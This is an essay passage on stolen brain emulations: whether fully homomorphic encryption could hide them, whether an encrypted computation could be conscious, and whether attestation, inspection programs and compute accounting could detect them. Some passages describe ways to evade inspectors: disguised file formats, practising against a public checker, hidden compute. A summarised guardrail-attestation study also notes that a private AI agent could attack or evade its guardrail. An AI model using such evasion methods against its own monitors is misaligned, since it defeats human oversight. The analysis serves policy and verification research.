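Running the emulation slowly therefore doesn't change how a second of torture feels, but it limits how many seconds the emulation experiences in a given time. This machine would produce 32 seconds of experience in a year, and an hour would take 114 years. If the offence is running a stolen copy at all, the thief commits it as soon as the copy starts, at any speed. If the law is mainly concerned with suffering, an inspector who arrives after a year is still early, because the copy can have suffered for at most 32 seconds.

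A slow run is also almost useless to a thief who wants the emulation to do work, because it might take months to answer a simple question. But the host can save the ciphertexts and continue the run later on faster machines, so a mind that has lived for only half a minute could still go on to experience decades of captivity.

### Which minds FHE could hide

Some improvement is likely. Fan and colleagues ran Llama 4.5 times as fast as an earlier method on the same hardware. If chips like the one in *WHET* perform as claimed once someone manufactures them, and software improves by another factor of seven or so, FHE would become about 100 times faster. That figure is a guess. Applied to the middle case, it gives these times for one experienced second:

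| What the encryption hides | Today | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron activity | 20 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Activity and synapse strengths | 10 hours | 6 minutes |
| The same, with false connections | 4.6 days | 1.1 hours |
| The same, with the wiring fully hidden | 200 years | 2 years |

If emulations existed, a torturer with a licensed brain file could already use FHE to conceal the victim's experience, provided that the victim did not need to form new memories. Someone with a stolen file would need at least the false connections. With those included, a very large data centre could currently run a few minutes of experience in its lifetime, and a hundredfold speed-up would raise that to hours. Forty unlicensed duplicates would cost forty times as much as one. If emulation requires the high level of detail, FHE cannot usefully hide a learning mind today, and even after the speed-up,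 one second of experience would take about six weeks to run.

The owner of a 200-megawatt site could not hide it from the electricity supplier, but could say that it was training an AI model. The slow version, at 7 megawatts, would attract less attention. A large order of FHE chips might be more revealing. According to Tom's Hardware, Heracles cannot run normal software or an operating system, so an owner who had bought thousands of Heracles chips could hardly claim to be using them for anything except encrypted computation.

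## Whether an encrypted computation could be a conscious mind

It isn't obvious that anyone would suffer if a thief ran a stolen brain emulation under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) and threw away the key. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a thought experiment about this in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, crediting it to his former student Andy Drucker. Someone runs a simulation of a person's brain under FHE and hides the only copy of the key in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer just turns random-looking strings into other random-looking strings. Aaronson asks whether it would still produce that person's consciousness.

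If encryption removed experience, someone who tortured a digital mind while running it encrypted would hurt nobody. A company could run encrypted copies of its best engineer without anyone experiencing the work, and the engineer could object to the copying only as theft. If encryption leaves experience intact, the copies are captives, and nobody without the key can check their condition.

### How a mind could think without its own key

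It may seem impossible for an encrypted person to think without the key to their own thoughts. Resch (2017) posed this as a dilemma on a mailing list. If the encrypted brain is conscious, it must somehow have access to its own states without the key. If it isn't, it is a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing.

The answer to the access problem is that only an outsider needs the key. A neuron receives signals and either fires or doesn't, without reading the brain it belongs to. Under FHE, the server combines the ciphertexts of those signals into a ciphertext of the result. If the person remembers her mother's face, the underlying values go through the same steps as they would without encryption. *Representation biases* (2025) similarly uses FHE to argue that brains and neural networks can compute with information that they don't store in any easily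 decodable form.

So the computation takes place whether or not anyone can read it. It is harder to say whether the computation is enough for experience.

### Starting from a mind on an ordinary computer

The most careful argument that an encrypted computation could be a conscious mind is in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), by jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong. The argument starts with an ordinary digital mind and changes one thing at a time until the mind is encrypted and the key no longer exists. It assumes that the physical facts determine the mental facts, so two physically identical worlds could not differ in what anyone believes or feels.

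It also assumes that a computer running a suitable program, such as a brain emulation, could be conscious. One of jessicata's reasons is an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose surgeons gradually replace a woman's brain with a simulation that behaves the same way. If the finished simulation felt nothing, her experience would have to fade or suddenly vanish during the operation, while she went on insisting that nothing had changed. jessicata adds that anyone who knew that no computer could be conscious would also know that we don't live in a computer simulation, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from the philosophy of mind.

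*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) separates three claims behind the idea that a computer could have a mind. They are that the brain's relevant activity is computable in principle, that a real machine could run the simulation, and that the simulation would preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on. A working emulation would be strong evidence for the first two claims, but people could still dispute the third.

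The strongest objection is that consciousness depends on biology. The philosopher John Searle holds that brains have causal powers that computers lack, and his defenders point out that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Aaronson replies, using an example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, that a simulated multiplication really does multiply the numbers. The dispute is then whether consciousness is more like a storm or multiplication. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that a digital simulation may lack consciousness if consciousness depends on chemistry or electromagnetic fields. If consciousness instead depends on how the parts of a system carry information and affect one another, calling the system a simulation doesn't show that anything is missing.

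No experiment has settled whether consciousness needs biology. If it does, an unencrypted emulation feels nothing either, so a biological requirement gives no reason to think that encryption itself would stop an emulation from feeling.

### Encrypting the mind while the key is at hand

jessicata next imagines that someone encrypts a conscious emulation and leaves the key beside the server. The encryption then hides nothing in practice. It is one more layer between the program and the hardware, like a virtual machine, and people who accept conscious programs have to tolerate some such layers.

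Suppose a company runs encrypted emulations as workers and decrypts their output, which might include papers about consciousness. jessicata finds it implausible that nobody experienced writing those papers, because the company would then have obtained the products of conscious thought without any conscious thought, just by adding encryption.

A sceptic could most plausibly reject the step from an unencrypted emulation to an encrypted one. In an unencrypted emulation, the same pattern of voltages could appear in memory whenever a particular neuron fires. Under FHE, the pattern differs each time, and nobody without the key could tell what those moments have in common. Someone might accept that computers can be conscious but insist that experience needs physical patterns that recur. jessicata calls this position "picky quasi-functionalism".

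A trusted execution environment also encrypts an emulation's memory, and few people would expect that to make the clinic's patient unconscious. The comparison with FHE is imperfect because the processor in such an environment decrypts the patient's data before computing on them, so the unencrypted patterns still occur inside the chip, while under FHE they never occur anywhere.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* requires the relevant computation to be a property of the physical system itself, not an arbitrary interpretation imposed on it. FHE could arguably meet this requirement. With TFHE, each encrypted bit has its own ciphertext, which depends on the ciphertexts of the bits that feed into it, so the server reproduces the brain's causal network. With CKKS, the match is looser because thousands of neurons can share one ciphertext.

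### Moving the key away and destroying it

Now someone moves the key away from the server, one centimetre at a time, until it is a light-year away. jessicata argues that no single move could affect the encrypted person. If one did, the person's experience would have to vanish at a particular centimetre or fade with distance, even though the server did the same thing throughout.

Arguments that proceed by tiny steps deserve suspicion. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Moving the key is different because it changes nothing in the server, whereas removing a grain changes the heap.

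Finally, someone destroys the distant key. If this immediately changed the person's experience in a way that affected their behaviour, it would send a signal faster than light. If it removed their experience without affecting their behaviour, they would become a zombie because of an event they could not observe. If someone later guessed the key, the experience would presumably have to come back.

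The best reply is that some properties depend on an object's history. Two banknotes can match atom for atom, yet one is a forgery because of where it was printed. Similarly, a ciphertext might represent pain only because of the key the tenant once used. jessicata rejects this, arguing that a mind shouldn't depend on distant past events that make no physical difference now. History might plausibly determine what a thought is about. It is harder to believe that it determines whether someone is in pain, though that is only an intuition.

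jessicata concludes that an encrypted mind with no key anywhere is "probably conscious", subject to ordinary philosophical uncertainty. The uncertainty accumulates over the steps. Someone who was sure that emulations can be conscious, but only 90 percent sure of each of the other three steps (encrypting the mind, moving the key and destroying it), would end up about 73 percent sure that the thief's victim was conscious.

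### Whether one ciphertext could hold two lives

Another objection is that an encrypted computation has no definite content. In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, the physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica (2023) starts with a device that has a knob, a switch and a pointer, each with two positions. It can compute any of eight logical functions, including AND and OR, depending on which positions people label "true".

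Stoica then proves a similar result for whole programs. If a program keeps its input in memory and counts its steps, someone can relabel the computer's states so that a run on one input counts as a run on any other. His examples of relabelling include simple ciphers and FHE. He concludes that if thinking were computation, a computer would have many thoughts at once, some of them contradictory. He argues that human minds don't have this ambiguity and therefore can't be just computations.

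If he is right, the ciphertexts on a thief's server might decrypt to a happy life with one key and a miserable life with another, and nothing about the server would determine which life was real.

With some ciphers, the same ciphertext can decrypt to different messages under different keys. A one-time pad shifts each letter of a message by a separate random amount. The ciphertext KQTWZ decrypts to BLISS if the shifts are 9, 5, 11, 4 and 7, and to AGONY if they are 10, 10, 5, 9 and 1. For any five-letter word, there is a key that decrypts KQTWZ to it. But the key has to be as long as the message, and a host can't run a brain on data encrypted this way, because multiplying two hidden numbers mixes them with the shifts, and no key chosen in advance can decrypt the product.

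An FHE key is far shorter than a brain file. The 24-kilobyte key in Matsuoka and colleagues' system has about 192,000 bits, so there are at most 2¹⁹²⁰⁰⁰ possible keys. A 100-terabyte brain file has 8 × 10¹⁴ bits. For any given ciphertext, the possible keys can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the possible files, and nearly all possible files are noise. A second key is thus extremely unlikely to produce another working brain.

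A false key would also have to keep giving consistent decryptions as the computation proceeds. In the integer scheme of van Dijk and colleagues, the key 1001 decrypts both 5,012 and 7,012 to 1. The table compares this key with a false one, 1251.

| Ciphertext | Decrypted with 1001 | Decrypted with 1251 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,012 | 1 | 0 |
| 7,012 | 1 | 0 |
| Their product, 35,144,144 | 1 (correct, since 1 × 1 = 1) | 1 (wrong, since 0 × 0 = 0) |

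The false key gives a believable reading of the first two numbers but fails after one multiplication. For a brain, it would have to keep giving believable readings through something like 10¹⁸ operations for every second of experience.

Stoica's relabelling doesn't have to use a key, so these tests don't refute his argument. To reinterpret a happy run as a miserable one, he pairs the happy state at each step with the state the miserable run would have reached by then. But writing out that list of pairs requires computing the miserable run, so the misery comes from the list and not from the server. Stoica says that extracting the alternatives takes a great deal of computation. By contrast, a decryption key stays the same size however long the person lives, so it can't contain the person's life.

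This suggests counting only interpretations that are short and stay fixed. In a comment on jessicata's post, Adele Lopez similarly suggests favouring mappings with short descriptions. Chalmers has proposed instead that the parts of the machine must correspond to the parts of the computation. Stoica answers that under this rule no computer could be universal, because universal machines simulate machines built quite differently. He may be right about what computer scientists mean by "computation", but a theory of consciousness can require more.

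A tenant could still deliberately create a file with two keys by running two emulations under separate keys and mixing their ciphertexts. One key might reveal a happy life and the other a miserable one. The server does twice the work, and if emulations are conscious, there are clearly two people. But an inspector given only the first key would see only the happy one.

### The arrow of time

Aaronson uses the encrypted brain, among other puzzles, to motivate a further condition for consciousness, which he explores without claiming it is true. He suggests that a conscious system must take part in the arrow of time by continually and irreversibly amplifying microscopic fluctuations into large-scale records, as an intrinsic part of how it works.

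Aaronson's criterion for consciousness requires more than giving off heat. A laptop produces heat irreversibly, but the voltages in its transistors don't depend on chance microscopic events. Someone could copy the voltages without damaging the laptop and predict everything the program would do. Aaronson calls this copyable level a "clean digital abstraction layer". Nobody knows whether a brain has one. Its behaviour might depend on details, such as the state of its sodium channels, that nobody could measure without destroying the brain.

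An encrypted brain would meet Aaronson's condition only if microscopic fluctuations played a part in the person's thinking. FHE encrypts digital data, but it can't be assumed to encrypt those fluctuations. Aaronson says they would be "in the clear" and would inevitably leak information. On this view, encryption could fully hide only an entirely digital mind, which would be unconscious.

Ordinary digital computers also fail the condition, as Aaronson says in the discussion below his text. On this view, a stolen emulation on an ordinary server would feel nothing, whether or not the thief encrypted it. Stoica's argument has the same consequence, since its conclusion is that no computation is a mind. Of the positions discussed here, only the requirement of recurring physical patterns and the claim that experience depends on the key imply that an encrypted emulation would feel nothing while an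 unencrypted one could still suffer.

One commenter objected that a perfect emulation would still insist it was conscious, so the reasons people give for believing in their own consciousness would have nothing to do with whether they were conscious. Aaronson replied that anyone could run a second copy, get the same answers and trace how the code produced them. He thinks people would then come to regard the emulation as no more conscious than a book. When asked whether an ethical system should have no concern for him if aliens could perfectly copy, predict and rewind him, he said yes.

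Aaronson would accept that the brain has a clean digital layer, and that he was wrong, if scanners could copy people's brains and predict their behaviour very accurately, apart from chance events. A thief's emulation might not be that accurate. Aaronson guesses that a copy could have someone's memories, temper and abilities without their consciousness, so an emulation that merely passed for its victim would leave the question open.

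He also asks what it means to kill or torture something that can be restored from a backup. The restored copy of a tortured emulation would not remember the pain, but anyone who thinks it hurt at the time is unlikely to agree that deleting the memory undoes it. Another commenter called it cowardly to treat torture as real only if evidence of it remains. Aaronson replied that missing evidence doesn't make suffering unreal, and that his view denies the suffering only where physical law rules out any evidence of it. A thief who burns the disks and the key does not make such evidence physically impossible.

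### What the physical facts would not reveal

jessicata argues that if an encrypted mind without a key can be conscious, then nobody could efficiently work out its contents from the physical facts. "Efficiently" here means in polynomial time, where the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The limit applies to any computer that physics allows, including a quantum computer.

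This conclusion assumes that FHE can resist every such computer. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would settle the open problem of whether P equals NP. The assumption would fail if someone found an efficient attack or if physics allowed machines more powerful than quantum computers. The mind would then become readable, but that would not affect the argument that it was conscious.

The encrypted person could know things that no outsider could find out. For example, she might read the decryption key on the wall of her simulated room. Even someone who knew the state of every particle in the server would have no feasible way to discover what she was reading.

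jessicata sees three ways to explain this:

- **Mind exceeds reality:** nobody could efficiently derive the person's experiences even from a complete description of reality.
- **Reality computes more than physics does:** our universe might, for example, be a simulation running on a more powerful kind of computer.
- **Reality contains more information than physics does:** facts about minds might exist in their own right, in addition to the facts about particles.

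jessicata finds the first explanation the least intuitive and favours the other two, either of which would mean that strict physicalism is false.

The encrypted mind is weak evidence for such a large conclusion. The product of two enormous primes determines which primes they were, even though nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover them. Similarly, the ciphertexts and the evaluation key almost certainly determine the hidden state, however long it would take to find. J Bostock, replying to jessicata, also prefers the first explanation and sees no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should make its contents easy to compute.

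jessicata's worry is that the first explanation seems to need an extra computation to produce the experience, with nowhere for that computation to happen. But the server has already done all the computing that the person's thoughts require. The extra work is only for an outsider who wants to translate the result.

### An inspector who knows everything about the server

An inspector who knows the voltage of every transistor at every moment still can't tell whether the person is in agony or asleep, even if the circuit and its wiring reveal the emulator and the victim's name. She also can't tell whether anyone is there at all, because the tenant might have encrypted random numbers instead of a brain's activity.

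She would also lack the evidence that people normally rely on. Aaronson points out that we judge dogs to be conscious and trees not to be by how they behave. An encrypted person shows no behaviour to anyone without the key. If the program sends out one block of ciphertext every second, an observer without the key can't tell whether the person is screaming or silent.

With the key, she could read the hidden state and watch the simulated person plead for help. She would then know which computation the server had run, but she would still have to decide whether a computation can suffer. She would face the same question if the thief had never encrypted the simulation.

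## Using attestation to show that a machine is not running a prohibited mind

A law could forbid running certain brain files even though people may never agree on whether a computation can suffer. Suppose it is a crime to run a copy of a person's brain without that person's consent. An inspector requests remote attestation from a suspect's server and receives a valid report. The report identifies the program the server loaded, but contains no information about whether such a copy is running.

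### From a program's presence to a mind's absence

To conclude that no stolen copy is running in the protected area, the inspector has to establish two things:

1. The measured program, unaltered, is the only software running there.
2. No input that the program accepts can make it run a stolen copy.

The report supports the first point if the hardware is sound and the measurement is complete. It gives no evidence for the second, which depends on what the program does with its inputs. Even if both points are established, her conclusion covers only one protected area of the server.

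A payroll program that multiplies hours by wage rates easily meets the second condition, because it produces payslips whatever numbers the tenant types in. But if tenants can write their own formulas, and the formulas can store results and repeat steps, the tenants have a programming language. With enough memory, a tenant could write a brain emulator in that language, and the payroll program would run it.

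Apple and WhatsApp already use attestation as evidence that something is absent. Apple promises that Private Cloud Compute keeps none of a user's data after answering a request, and WhatsApp makes a similar promise about messages in Private Processing. The evidence depends partly on what the software leaves out. Gloria Z describes the ideal as a system containing little more than the application and the core of an operating system. If experts have read such a system's code and found no way for it to store or forward messages, an attestation report that it is running is good evidence that it keeps none. The evidence is weaker if a flaw in the operating system lets an attacker change programs after the measurement.

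This reasoning is harder to apply to minds. To keep a message, a program must write it to a disk or send it somewhere, and designers can remove the parts that do so. An emulation needs only arithmetic and memory, which designers cannot remove because other programs, such as weather forecasts, need them too.

### Why no program can check every other program

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that could correctly tell an inspector, for every program, whether it would ever run a stolen copy. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

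A thief could exploit this by writing a program that searches for a whole-number solution to some equation and starts the stolen copy if it finds one. To judge the program correctly, the tool would have to determine whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no program can do this for every equation built from whole numbers by adding and multiplying, so a perfect tool cannot exist. Rice's theorem concerns only a program's results, not the steps it takes to reach them, but the argument about equations also covers the steps.

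The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of states, so in principle a tool could follow a program until it stopped or repeated a state. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, far too many to check.

The inspector could run the suspect program for a week and watch what it did. This would catch a thief who started a stolen emulation within that week and did not disguise it. But running the emulation for the test would mean running the victim again.

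Rice's theorem still allows a cautious tool that approves a program only when it can prove the program harmless. Such a tool would never approve a stolen copy, but it would also reject many lawful programs.

### An allow-list of exact programs

The simplest cautious approach is an allow-list. Experts can often prove something about a particular program, especially one written to be easy to check. Suppose an inspectorate reads 200 programs and lists their measurements. A server passes if its measurement is on the list and fails otherwise, so the inspectorate never has to work out what an unknown program does.

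A strict list of approved programs makes the machine less flexible. If each of the 200 programs has a monthly update, the inspectorate must review 2,400 versions a year. A scientist who writes a short script in the morning cannot run it that afternoon. The list would also exclude web browsers and most programming tools, because they run whatever code people give them. Gloria Z considers an even stricter version for AI, a chip with one model's numbers built permanently into its circuits. She thinks it is unlikely to meet the industry's needs because companies change their models often.

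Suppose the list of approved programs includes a simulator that epilepsy researchers use. It reads a file describing neurons and the synapses between them, and calculates how activity spreads. A thief loads the approved simulator and gives it a stolen brain file. The measurement matches the one on the list and the attestation report is accurate, but the server is now running the victim's mind.

The inspectorate could approve only a version of the simulator that refuses files with more than a million neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, so the thief would need about 86,000 copies, each running a small part of the brain and exchanging signals with the others. To prevent this, the approved version would also have to refuse to exchange signals while running. Researchers who needed to simulate more tissue would then need another method.

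A stricter version could accept no brain files and generate a network using only a published rule and a 256-bit random number. A scan of a person's brain contains far more information than 256 bits, so the number could not encode a stolen copy. The inspector could then validly infer from the report that no stolen copy is running in the protected area. The generated network might conceivably be a new mind, but it would not be a copy of anyone.

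### Measuring the data as well as the program

Researchers who study real brains need to load real wiring, so the inspector would want the report to identify the wiring file as well as the simulator. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that identifies AI models and their training data in this way. The system runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100. It hashes the inputs and outputs of each task and includes the hashes in the signed report, along with evidence from the GPU.

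PAL*M uses property attestation, in which a trusted authority publishes a list of the measurements that count as having a given property, and the verifier checks whether the reported measurement is on the list. For an emulation, the property might be that the person emulated consented, and the authority might be a public consent register.

Large files are difficult to measure because they do not fit in protected memory. The program reads records from an ordinary disk as it needs them, often in random order, and the host could alter the disk at any time. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record when the program reads it and combine the hashes in a way that does not depend on the order. In a simplified version, three records might hash to 17, 42 and 5. The hashes add up to 64 in any order, and changing a record would almost certainly change the sum. Real schemes use much larger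 numbers and make it hard to construct a different set of records with the same total. A 100-terabyte brain file would need a method like this.

The system added less than 11 percent to the running time of common tasks. Chantasantitam and colleagues also used a software tool to check the attestation protocol for logical flaws and found none. Their analysis excludes physical attacks, which a suspect host could carry out.

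Ansari suggests that attestation might show that a developer did not use a prohibited dataset to train an AI model. But a list of hashes of prohibited brain files would be almost useless, because a thief could change a file's hash by changing one bit, and an emulation would change its own file as it ran.

A list of permitted files works better. In the epilepsy example, the stolen file is not on the consent register, so the simulator does not load it. A lawful patient's file changes too, but the system hashes outputs as well as inputs, so it can add each new version to the register. If Monday's run starts from registered file A and ends with file B, Tuesday's run may start from B.

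Such a chain could also expose unlicensed duplicates. If forty machines reported starting from file B, the register would show forty branches where the licence allowed one. An honest clinic that restored a patient from a backup would also create a second branch and have to explain it. Copies on machines that sent no reports would not appear in the register.

The thief can defeat this design by submitting the stolen file to the register as an artificial network made for research. If the register's staff accept the file, they add its hash to the list, and all later attestation reports will correctly show that the machine is running a listed file. To prevent this, the staff would need a way to tell a scanned brain from an invented one, and to identify whose brain it was.

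Measuring inputs wouldn't reveal torture either. The attestation report might include a hash of everything the patient saw and heard, but a hash does not show whether the patient experienced a concert or a beating.

### An inspection program inside the protected area

An inspection program could examine the data itself without showing it to the inspector. The program would run beside the workload in the protected area and send out only "pass" or "fail".

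Nguyen and Ganapathy, in *EnGarde*, designed such a program for cloud companies. These companies used to scan customers' software for malware, but could not scan inside Intel's SGX enclaves. A trusted third party could have read the software for them, but customers would have had to reveal their secrets to it, and a government could have forced it to hand them over. EnGarde works as follows:

1. The cloud company and the customer agree on rules for the customer's code, and both read the inspection program.
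2. The company starts an enclave containing the inspection program, and both sides use remote attestation to check that it loaded correctly.
3. The customer sends the code to the enclave in encrypted form.
4. The inspection program decrypts the code, analyses its instructions and applies the rules.
5. The program informs the company whether the code passed and which pages of memory contain code, and nothing else.

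If the code passes, the host's operating system prevents anyone from changing it or adding to it. The customer's program runs at full speed because it is inspected only once, before it starts. Nguyen and Ganapathy tested EnGarde on software that imitated an SGX processor.

EnGarde would not catch the thief in the epilepsy example, because it checks only code and would approve the simulator without looking at the brain file. It also assumes that customers have not disguised their code, and that the cloud company and the customer distrust each other. Because the host is a suspect in a server inspection, the final lock on the code would have to be outside the host's operating system.

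Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Confidential Attestation*, made the inspection easier by giving most of the work to the tenant. Their system's compiler inserts a short check before every sensitive operation. Before the program writes to memory, for example, the check confirms that the address is inside the enclave. A small public verifier then rejects the program if any checks are missing. The verifier does not have to predict what the program will do, so Rice's theorem does not rule it out. Programs ran about 20 percent slower on average with all the protections on.

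The system can also limit how much information leaves the enclave, to as little as a single bit. This could reassure a clinic that feared the inspection would expose a patient's memories. But Liu and colleagues say their system is not meant to examine what a program is for. A verifier can find every instruction that writes to memory, but it cannot find a mind the same way, because no particular instruction shows that a program is running one.

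A program that inspected data could do better. If it could read the simulator's file format and had a scan of a woman whose brain file someone had stolen, it could compare the wiring in memory with her scan and send out "fail" if they matched. This would catch the thief in the epilepsy example even if the consent register had accepted the stolen file.

The thief's best response would be to disguise the brain. If the tenant can also choose the code, the thief could write a new emulator that stores the synapses in an unfamiliar format and decrypts only a few at a time. The thief could also wait until the inspection finished before loading the file, so the inspection program would have to keep checking. No inspection program can recognise every disguise. It could fail any data in a format it did not recognise, but lawful tenants would then have to use formats on an allow-list.

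### Proof-of-Guardrail

The closest working system is for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, which is meant to let users check that an agent is using a promised guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false answers, without the developer revealing the rest of the agent's design.

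The protected area first loads and measures a public program that contains the guardrail. The developer then loads the private agent, which the system does not measure. All the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the public program. With each answer, the user can receive a signed report containing the public program's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. This shows that the answer came through the published guardrail.

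Jin and colleagues tested the system on Amazon's cloud with two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 looks for unsafe content, and Loki checks facts by searching the web.

| Task | Time without TEE | Time with TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing the answer in that test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Checking with Loki | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Writing the answer in that test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

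The reported average increase is 34 percent, though the simple average of these four figures is 30. Creating a report took another tenth of a second. The rented machine cost about 18 times as much as a small ordinary one, mainly because the whole guardrail system has to stay in memory.

Jin and colleagues then tampered with the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed report in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100, and the verification step detected every change. This is good evidence that the signatures and hashes work, but little evidence of how well the guardrails work. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, and 41 percent of its warnings were false alarms. A report can be valid even when the guardrail missed something, because it shows only that the guardrail ran. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

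The guardrail's code is public, so a malicious developer can practise getting past it. A thief could likewise run an inspection program privately on altered versions of a stolen brain until one passed, and the inspector would never see the failed attempts. Keeping the inspection program secret would make this harder, but then honest tenants could no longer check that it protected their data.

The private agent might also attack the public program from inside, for example by running its own commands. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers supply only written instructions, not executable code. This restriction would help less against a stolen brain, because a brain file is data that an approved simulator can run.

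Even an accurate inspection program could produce mostly false alarms. If one workload in 10,000 is prohibited and the program wrongly fails 1 percent of lawful ones, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every prohibited workload. A failed inspection might justify a search, but it would be poor evidence for a conviction.

### An approved program working on ciphertext

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) can defeat an inspection program even when the software is not disguised. Suppose the allow-list includes an FHE evaluator, a program that runs circuits on encrypted data. Hospitals use it to analyse medical records on rented servers. A thief loads the same evaluator on an attested machine and gives it a circuit for emulating brains and an encrypted brain file. The attestation report correctly identifies the approved evaluator but does not show what the ciphertexts contain.

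Hashing the ciphertexts would not identify the brain file, and an inspection program in the protected area could not read them without the secret key.

The inspector could instead restrict the circuit. If the evaluator accepts only a circuit that classifies one small medical image and then stops, no encrypted input can turn that circuit into an emulator. A single run is too small to emulate a human brain, so the inspector can infer, without decrypting anything, that no brain is present.

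The restriction fails if the thief can combine many small runs. Even a circuit that only multiplies two encrypted numbers and adds a third could emulate a second of a person's life if a host ran it hundreds of quadrillions of times, feeding the results back in. The evaluator could refuse to accept its own earlier results, but the thief could make them look new by adding an encrypted zero. A limit on the number of runs would be more reliable, though it would also stop hospitals from doing large analyses.

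The inspectorate could require tenants to keep the secret key in the protected area, where an inspection program could use it. Tenants would then have to trust the chip maker and the hardware, which many of them chose FHE to avoid.

### How close workload attestation is to use

Two surveys published in 2026 rate how ready attestation is for policing AI systems, using four levels: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. Ansari's April survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates attestation of TEE workloads as "requires R&D" when it must run on AI accelerators and be secure enough for governance. One reason it gives is that protected GPUs could not yet work together. That is already partly out of date, because Asad and Grunseid tested eight B200s in one protected server in 2026, but large clusters remain a problem.

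The later survey, *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026), covers AI systems that are already trained and answering questions. It rates attestation of their work in a TEE as "near-term", or roughly two to three years away. The technology is already on sale, but the AI companies surveyed have not built it into the services they offer customers. The survey rates a certificate for each answer, tying that answer to the exact input, model and hardware, as "requires R&D", or roughly five to ten years away.

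The September ratings should not reassure an inspector much, because they measure whether the underlying technology is available, not whether it would withstand a determined cheat. In a separate analysis, Ansari finds none of the survey's 20 mechanisms adequate against a state that runs the AI system itself. The ratings also involve personal judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five.

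Both surveys are about AI, where an inspector can often check for a particular model or a required safety filter. An inspector looking for a stolen mind must also recognise it in whatever form the thief has chosen, so attestation is probably further from ready for that job.

### A definition that a program can apply

An inspection program can send a "fail" result only if someone has already turned the law into an exact test of the contents of a computer's memory. The program needs this test because it cannot hear witnesses or weigh an unusual case, as a judge can.

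The rule could protect named people, for example by prohibiting any network whose wiring matches at least 99 percent of a particular woman's scan. The inspectorate would then need a copy of her scan, or at least a detailed fingerprint of it, and would have to keep it from being stolen. If a thief had made the only scan of her brain, the inspectorate would have nothing to compare the network with. The law would also have to state how much an emulation could be changed before it no longer counted as her, and a thief could change it just enough to fall outside the rule.

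A rule based on size would be easier to apply. The law could, for example, require a licence for any simulation with more than a billion neurons and individually recorded synapses. The European Union's AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari points out that developers can stay below such a threshold by using more computing power when they run a model and less when they train it. A size limit for emulations would also miss minds built in unexpected ways, and it would require licences for large simulations that nobody believes to be minds.

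A law against causing suffering would be the hardest to turn into a program, because there is no agreed test for suffering in a computation. An inspection program might look for patterns that accompany pain in living brains, but it could flag an emulated patient with a headache and miss cruelty that produced no such pattern.

A brain file doesn't record whether the person emulated consented to being run. If a woman licensed a clinic to run her emulation and a thief copied the clinic's file, the two files would be identical. To tell the clinic from the thief, the inspection program would need a signed licence naming the machine allowed to run her, and even that wouldn't show whether she had signed it freely.

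## Accounting for all the computing a site does

Suppose the clinic runs an approved emulator on a registered brain file, the patient freely signed a licence for that machine, and every attestation report is true. The host could still be running an unlicensed duplicate of the same patient on the same server.

### What true reports leave out

On a server with eight GPUs, a dishonest host could give seven to the clinic's confidential virtual machine and the eighth to a hidden one. The clinic's report would not include the hidden machine or the identity of the hypervisor that started both machines.

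The host can also leave out whole servers. Valid reports from a thousand different chips show that those chips exist, but the building might contain ten more that never report.

Proposals for AI treaties often require the owner of a data centre to declare its work. In the version that Gloria Z describes, each entry in a log states that a certain server ran a certain program on certain data at a certain time, with hashes in place of the private contents. An inspector then has to check three properties of the log:

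- Accuracy means that the declared work really happened as described.
- Adherence to the rules means that the declared work was lawful. For an emulation, this could mean an approved emulator and a registered brain file.
- Completeness means that the log accounts for all the computing, apart from a remainder with a known upper limit. The remainder includes chips that nobody declared and hidden work on declared chips.

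Gloria Z, speaking for herself and not her institute, thinks trusted hardware and a thorough code review could perhaps establish the first two. She lists completeness among the problems with "no settled design".

### What one percent can hide

Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. All its declarations pass inspection, but 1 percent of its computing goes to something else:

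0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ hidden operations per second

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed a treaty whose strictest limit on training an AI model is 10²⁴ operations. The hidden share would reach that limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, which Gloria Z rounds to 100. An inspector who visited every three months might catch the developer before the training run reached the limit.

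A stolen emulation would do harm much sooner. The table applies the same hidden share to the low, middle and high estimates of an emulation's computing needs.

| Operations per experienced second | What the hidden 1 percent could run | Total experience after 116 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 100 minds at full speed | 32 years |
| 10¹⁸ | One mind, with one experienced minute every ten minutes | 12 days |
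| 10²² | One mind, with one experienced second every 28 hours | 100 seconds |

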